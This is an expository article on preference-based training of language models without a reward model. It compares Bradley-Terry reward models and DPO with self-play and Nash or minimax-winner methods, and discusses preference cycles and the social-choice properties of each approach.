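# Reinforcement learning from human feedback without a reward model: self-play preference optimisation and adversarial training

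## Learning from comparisons, and the game they define

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward, a number that the system receives as it acts, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system to increase the total. For many tasks, such as giving a helpful answer or doing a graceful backflip, nobody can write a formula for the reward, but most people can pick the better of two attempts. RLHF starts from these choices. Researchers developed it on simulated robots and video games and later applied it to language models.

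The system being trained is a policy, written $\pi$, which gives a probability to each action available in a given situation. A trajectory is the full sequence of situations and actions in one episode. For a language model, the trajectory is the prompt and the full response, and the policy gives a probability to every possible response.

Most RLHF methods convert the comparisons into a score and train the policy to raise it. A smaller group uses no score. These methods treat the comparisons as payoffs in a game between two policies and look for a policy that no other policy beats. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the score contributes and what it leaves out.

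### The two-stage pipeline

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) set the pattern for later work in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which clip was better. They trained a neural network on the answers to predict a reward for each moment, and used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to train the policy on the predicted reward while new comparisons came in. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback was enough for most of the tasks.

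Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the recipe to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that contractors had written. Contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

Stage one fits a reward model $r(x,y)$, a learned function that gives a score to a single response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability of preferring one response a logistic function of the difference in scores:

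$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When two responses have equal scores, raters pick each half the time. With a lead of 1, they pick the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and with a lead of 2, 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who wins. Only gaps between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing. To fit the scores, one minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ averaged over the data, where $y_w$ is the response the rater chose and $y_l$ the one the rater rejected.

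The preference labels are a noisy target. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In a separate test, their reward models were 72% accurate at predicting the choices of the contractors whose labels they had trained on, and 70% accurate for other contractors.

Stage two trains the policy by reinforcement learning to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

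The subtracted term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the fine-tuned model from which training began. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for it. A reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was fitted to, and without the penalty, the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

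The pipeline works. Contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The pipeline also remains the default. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) fits a separate reward model to each user and still treats Bradley-Terry fitting as the standard procedure.

Rafailov and colleagues also found a shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO). The stage-two objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one response's score is subtracted from another's, so one can put the policy into the Bradley-Terry loss and fit it to the comparisons without a reward network or reinforcement learning.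 *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as simpler to implement and more stable to train. DPO still has a reward, because the log-ratio gives each response a score, and it still makes the Bradley-Terry assumption.

### Preferences as payoffs

A preference function takes two responses where a reward model takes one. $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ as a response to $x$. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, work with this probability as it stands. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, rescale it to a margin,

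$$M(y,y') = 2P(y \succ y') - 1,$$

which runs from −1, where $y$ always loses, to +1, where it always wins. The margin is antisymmetric: $M(y,y') = -M(y',y)$, because whatever share of raters does not pick $y$ picks $y'$. It follows that $M(y,y) = 0$. A response ties with itself.

A preference model is a network trained to approximate this function. It takes both responses as input and predicts which one will be chosen. The Bradley-Terry formula converts any reward model into a preference function, but some preference functions cannot be derived from a reward model, because no set of scores can reproduce a cycle in which A is preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

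Munos and colleagues also argue that a reward model's scores depend on which policy produced its training data, because it scores each response relative to the others in that data, whereas a preference model takes both responses as input and, with enough data, should give the same answer whichever policy produced them. If raters followed the Bradley-Terry model, unlimited data from any policy that produces every response would recover the same scores, up to an additive constant. The scores depend on the policy when that assumption is false, because no set of scores can then match all the preferences. With limited data, a preference model will also be less accurate on pairs unlike those in its training data.

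Now let two players each choose a policy. The first receives the average margin

$$M(\pi,\pi') = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi'}\big[M(y,y' \mid x)\big],$$

and the second receives its negative. This is the preference game, and it is zero-sum. A minimax winner is a policy that does as well as possible against its worst opponent:

$$\pi^{*} \in \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\pi'}\, M(\pi,\pi').$$

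The name comes from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The same policy is called a von Neumann winner in work on bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks from a set of options, and a Nash equilibrium strategy in game theory.

The value of the game is zero, a tie, because either player can copy the other. Whatever policy $\pi$ the first player picks, the opponent can also pick $\pi$ and hold the payoff to $M(\pi,\pi) = 0$, so the first player cannot guarantee more than zero. By the same argument, the second player cannot hold the first below zero. When players may randomise, the most the first can guarantee equals the least to which the second can hold them, by von Neumann's minimax theorem, so both are exactly zero. *The relation between eigenvalue/eigenvector and matrix game* (2020) gives a short algebraic proof that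 the value is zero for any antisymmetric payoff matrix. In terms of probabilities, a minimax winner wins at least half the time against every other policy.

This guarantee only compares policies with each other, so if every available response is poor, the winner's responses will be poor too. When the raters do have a consistent score in mind, the response with the highest score beats or ties every other, and the minimax winner is the policy that maximises the reward.

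### A three-option example

The interesting case is a cycle. Suppose a language model can answer a question in three ways, X, Y and Z, and its users fall into three groups, a construction that Swamy and colleagues use in their experiments. A fraction $a$ of users care only about Y against Z, and prefer Y. A fraction $b$ care only about Z against X, and prefer Z. The remaining fraction $c$ care only about X against Y, and prefer X. Users who do not care about a pair split evenly on it. With $a = 0.5$, $b = 0.3$ and $c = 0.2$, the margins are:

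| | against X | against Y | against Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 0 | $c = 0.2$ | $-b = -0.3$ |
| **Y** | $-c = -0.2$ | 0 | $a = 0.5$ |
| **Z** | $b = 0.3$ | $-a = -0.5$ | 0 |

X beats Y 60% of the time, Y beats Z 75%, and Z beats X 65%, so any policy that always gives the same answer loses more than half the time to one of the other two answers.

The minimax winner plays X, Y and Z in the proportions $(a, b, c)$, here 50%, 30% and 20%. To check, take its average margin against each fixed answer:

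- against X: $0.5 \times 0 + 0.3 \times (-0.2) + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0$
- against Y: $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0 + 0.2 \times (-0.5) = 0$
- against Z: $0.5 \times (-0.3) + 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0$

An opponent who mixes the three answers gets an average of zeros, so no opponent does better than a tie. Other policies can be beaten. Always answering Y wins only 40% of the time against X, even though Y has the best average record against the field. Giving each answer a third of the time wins only 45% of the time against an opponent who always answers Y.

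X gets half of the probability, although only a fifth of users prefer it to either of the other answers. It needs this much weight to keep Y from profiting. Y gains 0.5 whenever it meets Z and loses 0.2 whenever it meets X, so X has to appear two and a half times as often as Z for the two to cancel. Each answer's weight equals the margin between the other two. The minimax winner therefore protects against being beaten, but it does not provide proportional representation, in which each group would get its favourite answer in proportion to its size.

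### Regret and the Hedge update

A game with three options can be solved by hand, but a language model has far too many possible responses to list. The methods that look for a minimax winner use repeated play, with algorithms from online learning.

In each round $t$ the learner chooses a distribution $p_t$ over options and then learns the payoff $u_t(y)$ of each one, for instance its margin against the opponent's current policy. After $T$ rounds the learner's regret is the gap between what the best fixed choice would have earned and what the learner did earn:

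$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = \max_{p} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[u_t(y)] - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_t}[u_t(y)].$$

An algorithm is no-regret if $\mathrm{Reg}(T)/T$ goes to zero for every sequence of payoffs. Regret compares the algorithm with the best single choice in hindsight, held fixed for all rounds, rather than with the best choice in each round, which no algorithm could match.

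Hedge, also called multiplicative weights, is the standard example. It multiplies each option's probability by an exponential of its payoff and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one:

$$p_{t+1}(y) = \frac{p_t(y)\,\exp\big(\eta\, u_t(y)\big)}{\sum_{z} p_t(z)\,\exp\big(\eta\, u_t(z)\big)}.$$

The step size $\eta$ controls how fast the probabilities change. Swamy and colleagues use a bound in which, with a suitable $\eta$, average regret over $n$ options after $T$ rounds is at most $4\sqrt{\log n / T}$. For three options and 10,000 rounds, this is about 0.04.

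In the example, suppose both players start by giving each answer a third of the time. The expected payoffs are then −0.033 for X, 0.1 for Y and −0.067 for Z, and one step of Hedge with $\eta = 1$ moves the learner to 32% X, 37% Y and 31% Z. This is the right response to an even mixture, but it moves Y further from its 30% share in the minimax winner. If the opponent is also learning, the growth in Y will eventually make X profitable, then Z, then Y again, so the policies cycle.

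When two no-regret learners play each other in a zero-sum game, the mixture of all the policies each has used approaches an equilibrium strategy, with an error no larger than the sum of their average regrets. *On incremental deployability* (2018) describes how, in rock-paper-scissors, the current strategy moves away from the even mixture while the average of Hedge's strategies converges to it. Swamy and colleagues prove that one learner playing against itself is enough for this convergence, because the preference game is antisymmetric.

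### Judging a whole trajectory

A rater who compares two trajectories may be adding up how good each moment was. Christiano and colleagues say that a reward function generates the rater's preferences if the rater prefers one trajectory to another whenever its total reward is higher. The reward at each step depends only on what the system observes and does at that step. Such preferences are called Markovian, after the property that the present state holds everything relevant about the past.

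Many preferences are non-Markovian, meaning that they depend on the whole trajectory and can't be written as a sum of rewards on the current state and action. For example, almost nobody wants lasagne seven nights in a row, even if it is their favourite dinner. But if each dinner had its own score and the week's value were the total, that would be the best week. The value of lasagne on Thursday depends on what was served from Monday to Wednesday, and a score for Thursday alone can't capture this. Swamy and colleagues test a version of this problem on simulated robots, where the best trajectory earns as much reward as possible overall but stays under a cap during its last quarter.

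This problem comes from assigning rewards step by step, which a reward model doesn't have to do. One could include the menu so far in the state, and Christiano and colleagues note that a recurrent network could learn a reward from the whole sequence of observations. InstructGPT's reward model scores a complete response at once, so it can already give a lower score to an answer that repeats itself.

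### What "without a reward model" means

A method in this family still needs a way to compare two outputs. It can ask people, use a preference model fitted to human comparisons, or prompt a language model to pick the better answer. Munos and colleagues suggest starting with a prompted language model and training it further on human choices. "Without a reward model" means that no network gives a response a fixed score of its own. The policy may still learn from a trained model's comparisons rather than directly from people.

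People seldom do the judging during training because it takes so many comparisons. In one set of Swamy and colleagues' robot experiments, where a short program did the judging, their method used about a million comparisons and the reward-model baseline used 2.5 million, though they had tuned neither to use fewer. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds per pair, so a million comparisons would take them between 800 and 1,400 hours. Comparisons also take more computation than scores, since the policy has to produce at least two responses to a prompt before either has a payoff.

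The literature uses terms loosely, and three methods have names that are easy to confuse. SPO, or Self-Play Preference Optimization, is a general algorithm from Swamy and colleagues that rewards a trajectory for the share of the policy's other trajectories it beats. They tested it on control tasks. SPPO, introduced by Wu and colleagues (2024) in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, has the same full name but is a method for fine-tuning language models. Its judge is PairRM, a trained network that its creators call a preference model and *S-SPPO* (2026), a follow-up, calls a reward model. SPIN, introduced by Chen and colleagues (2024) in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, uses no preference judgements and trains a language model to favour the demonstrations in its fine-tuning data over its own responses.

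## Whether one score per response is enough

A preference model looks like the safer choice because it can represent cycles in preferences, which a reward model cannot, but scores have practical advantages. How much scores leave out depends on how often preferences contain cycles and what a policy should do when cycles occur.

### What a single score buys

The most obvious advantage of giving each response a single score is that ranking takes less computation. To rank $K$ candidate responses to a prompt, a reward model evaluates each one once, while a network that compares two responses at a time needs $K(K-1)/2$ evaluations. For 4 candidates, that is 4 evaluations versus 6, and for 64 candidates, it is 64 versus 2,016. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies this quadratic growth as the main obstacle to using pairwise networks at scale.

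Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), a self-play method for language models, was built for general preferences, but in practice it goes back to scores because estimating win rates takes so many comparisons. In theory, DNO rewards a response for its average win rate against the policy's own samples. In the practical version, which Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) re-implemented in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, a judge such as GPT-4o rates each response once against a rubric. The ratings stand in for win rates, and the policy trains on pairs whose ratings differ by a wide margin. Ratings of the responses to one prompt cannot form a cycle, so the procedure loses any cycles in the judge's preferences before training begins.

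Fitting scores also averages out noise in the comparisons. Ten responses form 45 pairs, and a preference function may assign each pair its own probability. A reward model has only nine free numbers to fit, since adding a constant to every score doesn't change its predictions. Each comparison therefore affects the predictions for many other pairs. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model scores A 1 point above B and B 1 point above C. It then predicts that A beats C 88% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. One rater's mistake about A and B has less effect when other comparisons constrain the same scores. When Swamy and colleagues flipped preference labels at random, a reward model did noticeably better than their self-play method on some tasks. However, their method used the raw labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether a preference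 model would have averaged out the noise as well.

Scores can be useful even when the judge is inconsistent. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) studied AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares other models' answers with those of a fixed baseline. They found that the judge's preferences contained cycles and that the ranking changed with the choice of baseline. They then had the judge compare 20 models with each other and fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the results. The ranking's Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, rose from 95.0% to 96.4%, and its Kendall correlation rose from 82.1% to 86.3%. Some of the gain may come from the wider set of opponents, but using scores did not lower the correlation.

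The last advantage of a reward model is credit assignment, which means working out which steps of a long episode made it good or bad. A comparison of two trajectories only shows which was better overall. A reward model can learn from many comparisons to score individual steps, and the policy can then be trained to repeat the good ones. This should help most on simulated robots, but Swamy and colleagues found no consistent benefit there when the labels were correct. It helps less with language models, because a reward model such as InstructGPT's gives one score to the complete response.

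### A counterexample with three responses

Swamy and colleagues prove that training on a reward can miss the minimax winner however much data one has. Their example has three responses. Raters prefer $a$ to $b$ 70% of the time, always prefer $b$ to $c$, and always prefer $c$ to $a$. The margins are:

| | against a | against b | against c | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0 | 0.4 | −1 | −0.6 |
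| **b** | −0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| **c** | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

In a three-way cycle, the minimax winner weights each response by the margin between the other two. Here the weights are 1, 1 and 0.4, which rescale to probabilities of 5/12, 5/12 and 1/6. Against a rival that always answers $a$, this policy's average margin is $-\tfrac{5}{12} \times 0.4 + \tfrac{1}{6} \times 1 = 0$, and it is also zero against a rival that always gives either of the other two responses.

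Swamy and colleagues assume the fitted scores are $(0, 1, 0)$ because they expect the reward model to peak at $b$. With a uniform reference policy, the trained policy then gives $a$ and $c$ equal probability for any penalty strength $\beta$. The minimax winner gives $a$ 2.5 times the probability of $c$, so no choice of $\beta$ makes the two policies match.

The scores $(0, 1, 0)$ are a simplification, but the conclusion survives without it. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of comparisons for each pair. The Bradley-Terry fit makes each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins. By symmetry the scores have the form $(-s, s, 0)$, and since $b$ wins 0.3 of its comparisons with $a$ and all of its comparisons with $c$,

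$$\sigma(2s) + \sigma(s) = 1.3, \qquad s \approx 0.42.$$

At $\beta = 1$ the scores $(-0.42, 0.42, 0)$ give a policy of about $(0.21, 0.48, 0.31)$. A rival that always answers $b$ beats it 62% of the time. As the penalty weakens, the policy approaches always answering $b$, which loses 70% of the time to a rival that always answers $a$. At every finite $\beta$ the policy gives $b$ more probability than $a$, while the minimax winner gives them equal probability.

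DPO has the same problem, since it fits the same scores through the policy's log-ratios. Swamy and colleagues show that the uniform policy has a lower DPO loss than the minimax winner at every $\beta$. The minimax winner's log-ratios are equal for $a$ and $b$, which is no better than a coin flip on that pair. They rank $c$ below both, which is right against $b$ and equally wrong against $a$, but the error raises the logarithmic loss by more than the success lowers it.

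Swamy and colleagues call $b$ the Copeland winner. In voting theory, that means the option that beats the most others, but here all three responses tie because each beats one and loses to one. Their formula instead adds up margins, which ranks the responses by what voting theorists call the Borda score. This matters because a Bradley-Terry fit also ranks responses by Borda score when every pair is equally common in the data. A response with a higher Bradley-Terry score always has more predicted wins, and the fit makes predicted wins equal actual wins, so the Bradley-Terry scores rank the responses by total wins.

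### Scores depend on who is compared with whom

The ranking can change when some pairs are more common than others. Munos and colleagues argue that a reward model depends on the policy that produced its training data, and the three-response example illustrates this. Suppose the data come from a policy that answers $a$ and $c$ 45% of the time each and $b$ 10% of the time. Comparisons between $a$ and $c$ are now 4.5 times as common as comparisons between $b$ and either of the others. The fitted scores become about −1.97 for $a$, −0.21 for $b$ and 0 for $c$. The underlying preferences are the same, but $c$ now has the highest score even though it loses to $b$ every time. A preference model with enough data would still predict that $b$ beats $c$.

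Munos and colleagues also point out that a higher average score need not mean more wins, even when raters follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. For example, suppose one policy always produces a response that scores 1, and a second produces a response that scores 20 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. The second policy has the higher average, 2 against 1, but wins only 34% of comparisons. This conflict arises only when the choice of policies is limited. Otherwise, always producing the response that scores 20 would give both the highest average and the most wins.

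The main example from Munos and colleagues is a divided population. Type 1 people prefer $y_2$ to $y_1$, type 2 people prefer $y_1$ to $y_3$, and type 3 people prefer $y_3$ to $y_2$. Everyone is indifferent about the other pairs. If the types are equally common, the minimax winner gives each response a third of the time. If type 1 shrinks to 30% and the others grow to 35% each, these proportions change only slightly, to 35% $y_1$, 35% $y_2$ and 30% $y_3$. A reward model now gives $y_1$ a slightly higher score than the others, so a policy that maximises the score gives $y_1$ every time. If type 1 had grown instead, the same policy would give $y_2$ every time. Munos and colleagues think the minimax winner's gradual change is better aligned with the diversity of the population.

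The abrupt switch depends on maximising the score without a penalty. The scores here are tiny, about 0.03 for $y_1$, −0.03 for $y_2$ and 0 for $y_3$. With a penalty coefficient of $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference, the trained policy would give the responses 34%, 32% and 33% of the time, which is at least as even as the minimax winner. At $\beta = 0.01$ it would give $y_1$ 96% of the time. The example therefore matters when the penalty is weak, and Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, describe the coefficient as typically small in practice.

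Swamy and colleagues make a similar argument with two responses, each preferred by half the raters. A small fitting error gives one a slightly higher score, so the policy learns to produce it almost exclusively and leaves half the population unsatisfied. This argument applies equally to the preference game. If a preference model estimates that 51% of people prefer the first response, that response beats the second, and the minimax winner always produces it. The game can't prevent this kind of collapse without a cycle in the preferences, and two responses can't form one.

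### How often cycles occur

Liu and colleagues show when a score can capture the direction of every majority preference, meaning that $r(y) > r(y')$ whenever most people prefer $y$ to $y'$. This requirement is much weaker than the Bradley-Terry formula. If no pair ties, such a score exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle (a Condorcet cycle). Without a cycle, the majority preferences rank the responses, and numbering them from worst to best gives the score.

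Looking for cycles of three is also enough. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. The same argument shortens any longer cycle.

The Bradley-Terry model can fail even when preferences contain no cycle. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, the model requires A to beat C almost 99% of the time. If A beats C only 60% of the time, the order is still consistent, but no Bradley-Terry scores reproduce all three percentages.

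**Cycles in theory.** For three responses, Liu and colleagues drew the shares of the population holding each of the six possible rankings at random, and about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. For more responses they use a Luce model, in which each person draws a ranking at random. The person picks a first choice with probability proportional to a positive weight $\lambda_i$, then a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. With at least three labellers, and weights that stay within fixed bounds, the probability of at least one cycle among $n$ responses is at least

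$$1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

for positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. A language model has an enormous number of possible responses, so Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models will almost certainly fail to capture human preferences.

The result is weaker than it looks, because it concerns the votes of a fixed panel of labellers. Under the Luce model, the odds that a person picks $y_i$ before $y_j$ are always $\lambda_i$ to $\lambda_j$, whichever other responses the person picks first. In the population from which the panel comes, therefore,

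$$P(y_i \succ y_j) = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j},$$

which is the Bradley-Terry model with $r(y_i) = \log \lambda_i$. The population has no cycles. They appear in the panel because a handful of people is a noisy sample, and for any given set of responses with different weights, they become rare as the panel grows. If the policy only has to satisfy the people on the panel, their cycles are real. If the panel stands in for a wider public, the Luce model is a case in which a score is exactly right.

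A cycle also does little harm if a response outside it beats all the others. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats them 53%, 52% and 51% of the time. The minimax winner always gives the fourth, and so would a policy that maximised a score fitted to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair. The harm therefore depends on whether there is a Condorcet winner, a response that beats all the others. Liu and colleagues prove that, with three labellers and $n$ responses, the probability of a Condorcet winner falls roughly as $n^{-1/2}$ under the Luce model, so it is about ten times lower for 10,000 responses than for 100. This result has the same limitation, since under that model the response with the largest weight beats every other in the population.

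The evidence these papers cite for cycles in human preferences is older than language models. Swamy and colleagues cite Tversky's 1969 work on individual choice and a 1954 paper by May on combining preferences, and Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 paper by Kurrild-Klitgaard for cycles in real-world data. Munos and colleagues leave open whether individuals have cyclic preferences and base their argument on disagreement between people.

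The usual ways of collecting feedback also make cycles hard to find. InstructGPT's contractors ranked several responses at once, and one person's ranking cannot contain a cycle. Finding a cycle in a group's preferences requires many raters for each of the three pairs among the same three responses. Telling a true 55% preference from an even split takes about 400 raters per pair, which gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Datasets that collect a few labels on each of many prompts will not show whether such cycles exist.

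**Cycles in language-model judges.** There are better measurements of cycles for the language models that often replace human raters. Xu and colleagues chose four sets of three models and had a judge compare the answers within each set, two at a time, on AlpacaEval's instructions. The judge saw each pair twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the results. They then counted the instructions on which the judge's three preferences were inconsistent.

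| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between all three | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Clear gap, then a narrow one | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Narrow gap, then a clear one | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All three close | 8.5% | 20.9% |

A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate is close to that. Xu and colleagues suspect that it cannot tell the answers apart and relies on biases, such as favouring whichever answer comes first. GPT-4-Turbo is much more consistent, and it produces cycles most often when the three models are close in quality. When Xu and colleagues averaged its preferences over all the instructions, they found no cycle among the 20 models. *ELSPR* (2025), which proposes a way to clean judges' training data, reports that rewording the request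 with six prompt templates brought limited improvement.

These cycles are errors by a single judge, so they are not evidence that disagreement between people produces cycles. When a cycle does come from groups of people who want different things, there is a case for randomising between the answers so that each group gets something. When it comes from one judge's inconsistency, randomising only copies that inconsistency into the policy, and a score that averages over comparisons is probably better.

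The line between the two is less sharp for a model that is sampled repeatedly. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains cycles in language models' own choices as a mixture of several orderings that are each consistent. On this account, a model behaves like a small population, and the separate orderings can be recovered from its combined choices.

Cycles can also come from conflicting criteria. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats performance measures as voters and looks for cycles among language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. It takes three measures at a time from a set of six, which includes accuracy, running time and output length, and uses their votes to decide which of two models is better. It found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. That rate is weak evidence about human raters, because the search covered every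 combination of three measures and needed only one cycle per subject. But the result suggests how a rater who cares about accuracy, speed and brevity might have cyclic preferences.

### Separating the score from the cycle

One need not choose between a score and a general preference function. Huang and colleagues use a result from game theory by which any antisymmetric preference function splits uniquely into two parts:

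$$s(y, y') = \big[f(y) - f(y')\big] + c(y, y').$$

The first part is transitive, meaning it comes from a score $f$. The second is purely cyclic, so each response's average against all the others is zero. Huang and colleagues apply this decomposition to the log-odds of the preference probability, but it also works on margins.

In the three-response counterexample, the values of $f$ are the average margins, which are −0.2 for $a$, 0.2 for $b$ and 0 for $c$. Based on these values alone, $a$ should lose to $b$ by 0.4, but it wins by 0.4, so the cyclic part contributes 0.8. It also contributes 0.8 for $b$ against $c$ and for $c$ against $a$. The preferences are thus a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each win is by 0.8, plus a small advantage for $b$, which is the only part a reward model can represent.

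Huang and colleagues build a preference model, called Hybrid Reward-Cyclic (HRC), with a separate output for each part:

$$s(y_i, y_j) = r(y_i) - r(y_j) + v_i^{\top} W v_j.$$

Here $r$ is an ordinary reward, and $v_i$ is a vector of length 1 that the network computes for response $y_i$. The matrix $W$ satisfies $W^{\top} = -W$, so the last term changes sign when the responses swap places. In two dimensions, each $v_i$ is a point on a circle, and a response beats those up to half a turn ahead of it, so three evenly spaced points form a cycle.

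The network processes each response once and outputs $2d+1$ numbers, where $2d$ is the length of the vector. Comparing two responses then takes only a small calculation, so reward models lose most of their computational advantage.

An earlier design, the General Preference Model, uses the vectors alone. In two dimensions, it can't represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. The members would all have to lie in the half-circle ahead of that response, and points in one half-circle don't form a cycle. More dimensions help, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of dimensions, there is some cycle for which the model can't represent a dominant response. HRC avoids the problem by giving the dominant response a high score.

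HRC improved on the earlier models on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models. With the small language model Gemma-2B-it, for example, the gain was 1.23 percentage points. This modest gain suggests that one score per response captures most of what the benchmark measures. The extra outputs may help for reasons unrelated to cycles in human preferences.

Huang and colleagues pair HRC with a training method called Dynamic Self-Play Preference Optimization (DSPPO), in which the policy plays a preference game whose payoffs change over time. Training starts with the transitive part, so that the policy first learns what is better overall, then adds the cyclic part until the policy is playing the full game. The goal is still a Nash equilibrium of the full game. With HRC as the judge, DSPPO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 44.75% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Huang and colleagues report that this is well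 above SPPO's win rate with either a Bradley-Terry model or the General Preference Model as the judge.

### Whether a lottery is a good way to combine preferences

If a population's preferences contain a cycle at the top, the minimax winner is a lottery over responses, which social choice theorists have studied as a "maximal lottery". This lottery has two properties that scores lack.

One property of minimax winners is consistency between populations. If two groups have the same minimax winner, it is also a minimax winner for the merged group. This holds because a policy $p$ with a margin of at least zero against every opponent under the preferences $M_1$ and $M_2$ also has one under any weighted average of them. Swamy and colleagues note that this property is useful for combining datasets. They credit it to Brandl and colleagues (2016), who showed that no deterministic rule can have both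 this property and certain other desirable ones.

The other concerns duplicates, which are common because a language model can phrase an answer in many ways. If a response is split into two equivalent versions, a minimax winner can divide that response's probability between them and leave the rest unchanged. With scores, however, adding a duplicate can change which response ranks highest. In the counterexample, adding a duplicate of $a$ changes the total margins to 0.2 for $b$ and 1 for $c$. The highest-scoring response is now $c$ instead of $b$, only because the data contain another version of a response that $c$ beats.

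The minimax winner also respects clear majorities. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, ask which payoffs preserve this. They replace the preference probability in the game with a function $\Psi$ of it, and assume that no two responses tie. A method is Condorcet consistent if it always gives the Condorcet winner when there is one. It is Smith consistent if it only gives responses from the Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members all beat everything outside the group. For continuous $\Psi$, the conditions for Smith consistency are

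$$\Psi(t) + \Psi(1-t) = 2\Psi(\tfrac{1}{2}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Psi(t) < \Psi(\tfrac{1}{2}) \;\text{ for } t < \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The plain probability meets both conditions, and so do many other functions. Condorcet consistency requires even less, which Shi and colleagues take as a sign of robustness. A preference model can get the percentages wrong and still lead to the Condorcet winner, provided it correctly predicts which response wins each comparison. This is hardest when the probability is near 50%, because a small error can reverse the winner.

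These conditions do not determine how often to give each response in a cycle. If the payoff depended only on which response wins, the minimax winner in the counterexample would give each response a third of the time instead of 5/12, 5/12 and 1/6. The merging argument is one reason to prefer the plain probability as the payoff, because it relies on payoffs averaging when groups are merged.

The minimax winner's respect for majorities is also the main objection to it. Suppose that 51% of people think A is the best of three responses, 49% think it is the worst, and 90% prefer B to C. A beats B and C by 51% to 49%, so the minimax winner is always A, and almost half the population always gets the response it likes least. A score fitted to equal numbers of each pair would favour B, which only 5% of people rank last. The two methods disagree even though there is no cycle, because the score depends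 on the size of B's lead over C, while the minimax winner depends only on whether any response beats A. People who think an assistant should look for compromises will prefer the score, while those who think the choice between A and B should not depend on how either compares with C will prefer the minimax winner.

Liu and colleagues present the lottery as a way to preserve minority preferences. They prove that, without ties, it gives more than one response exactly when there is no Condorcet winner (a response that beats every other by majority). When there is one, a minority of 49% can get nothing. When the minimax winner does randomise, the smallest group can get more than its share. In the population of Munos and colleagues, type 1 makes up 30% of the people but gets 35% of the responses.

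One might instead want a policy to match the population, so that if 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, it gives A 60% of the time. Shi and colleagues call this preference matching. They show that no smooth payoff computable from pairwise preferences guarantees a unique equilibrium equal to the target policy, even when the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. In this example, the ordinary preference game leads to a policy that gives A every time. The two-stage pipeline can match the 60/40 split if the reference policy is uniform and $\beta = 1$, because the trained policy is then proportional to $\exp(r)$, where $r$ is the reward fitted to these preferences. This is a special case, since a language model's reference policy is far from uniform, but it shows that a policy can learn to vary its responses without being trained through a game.

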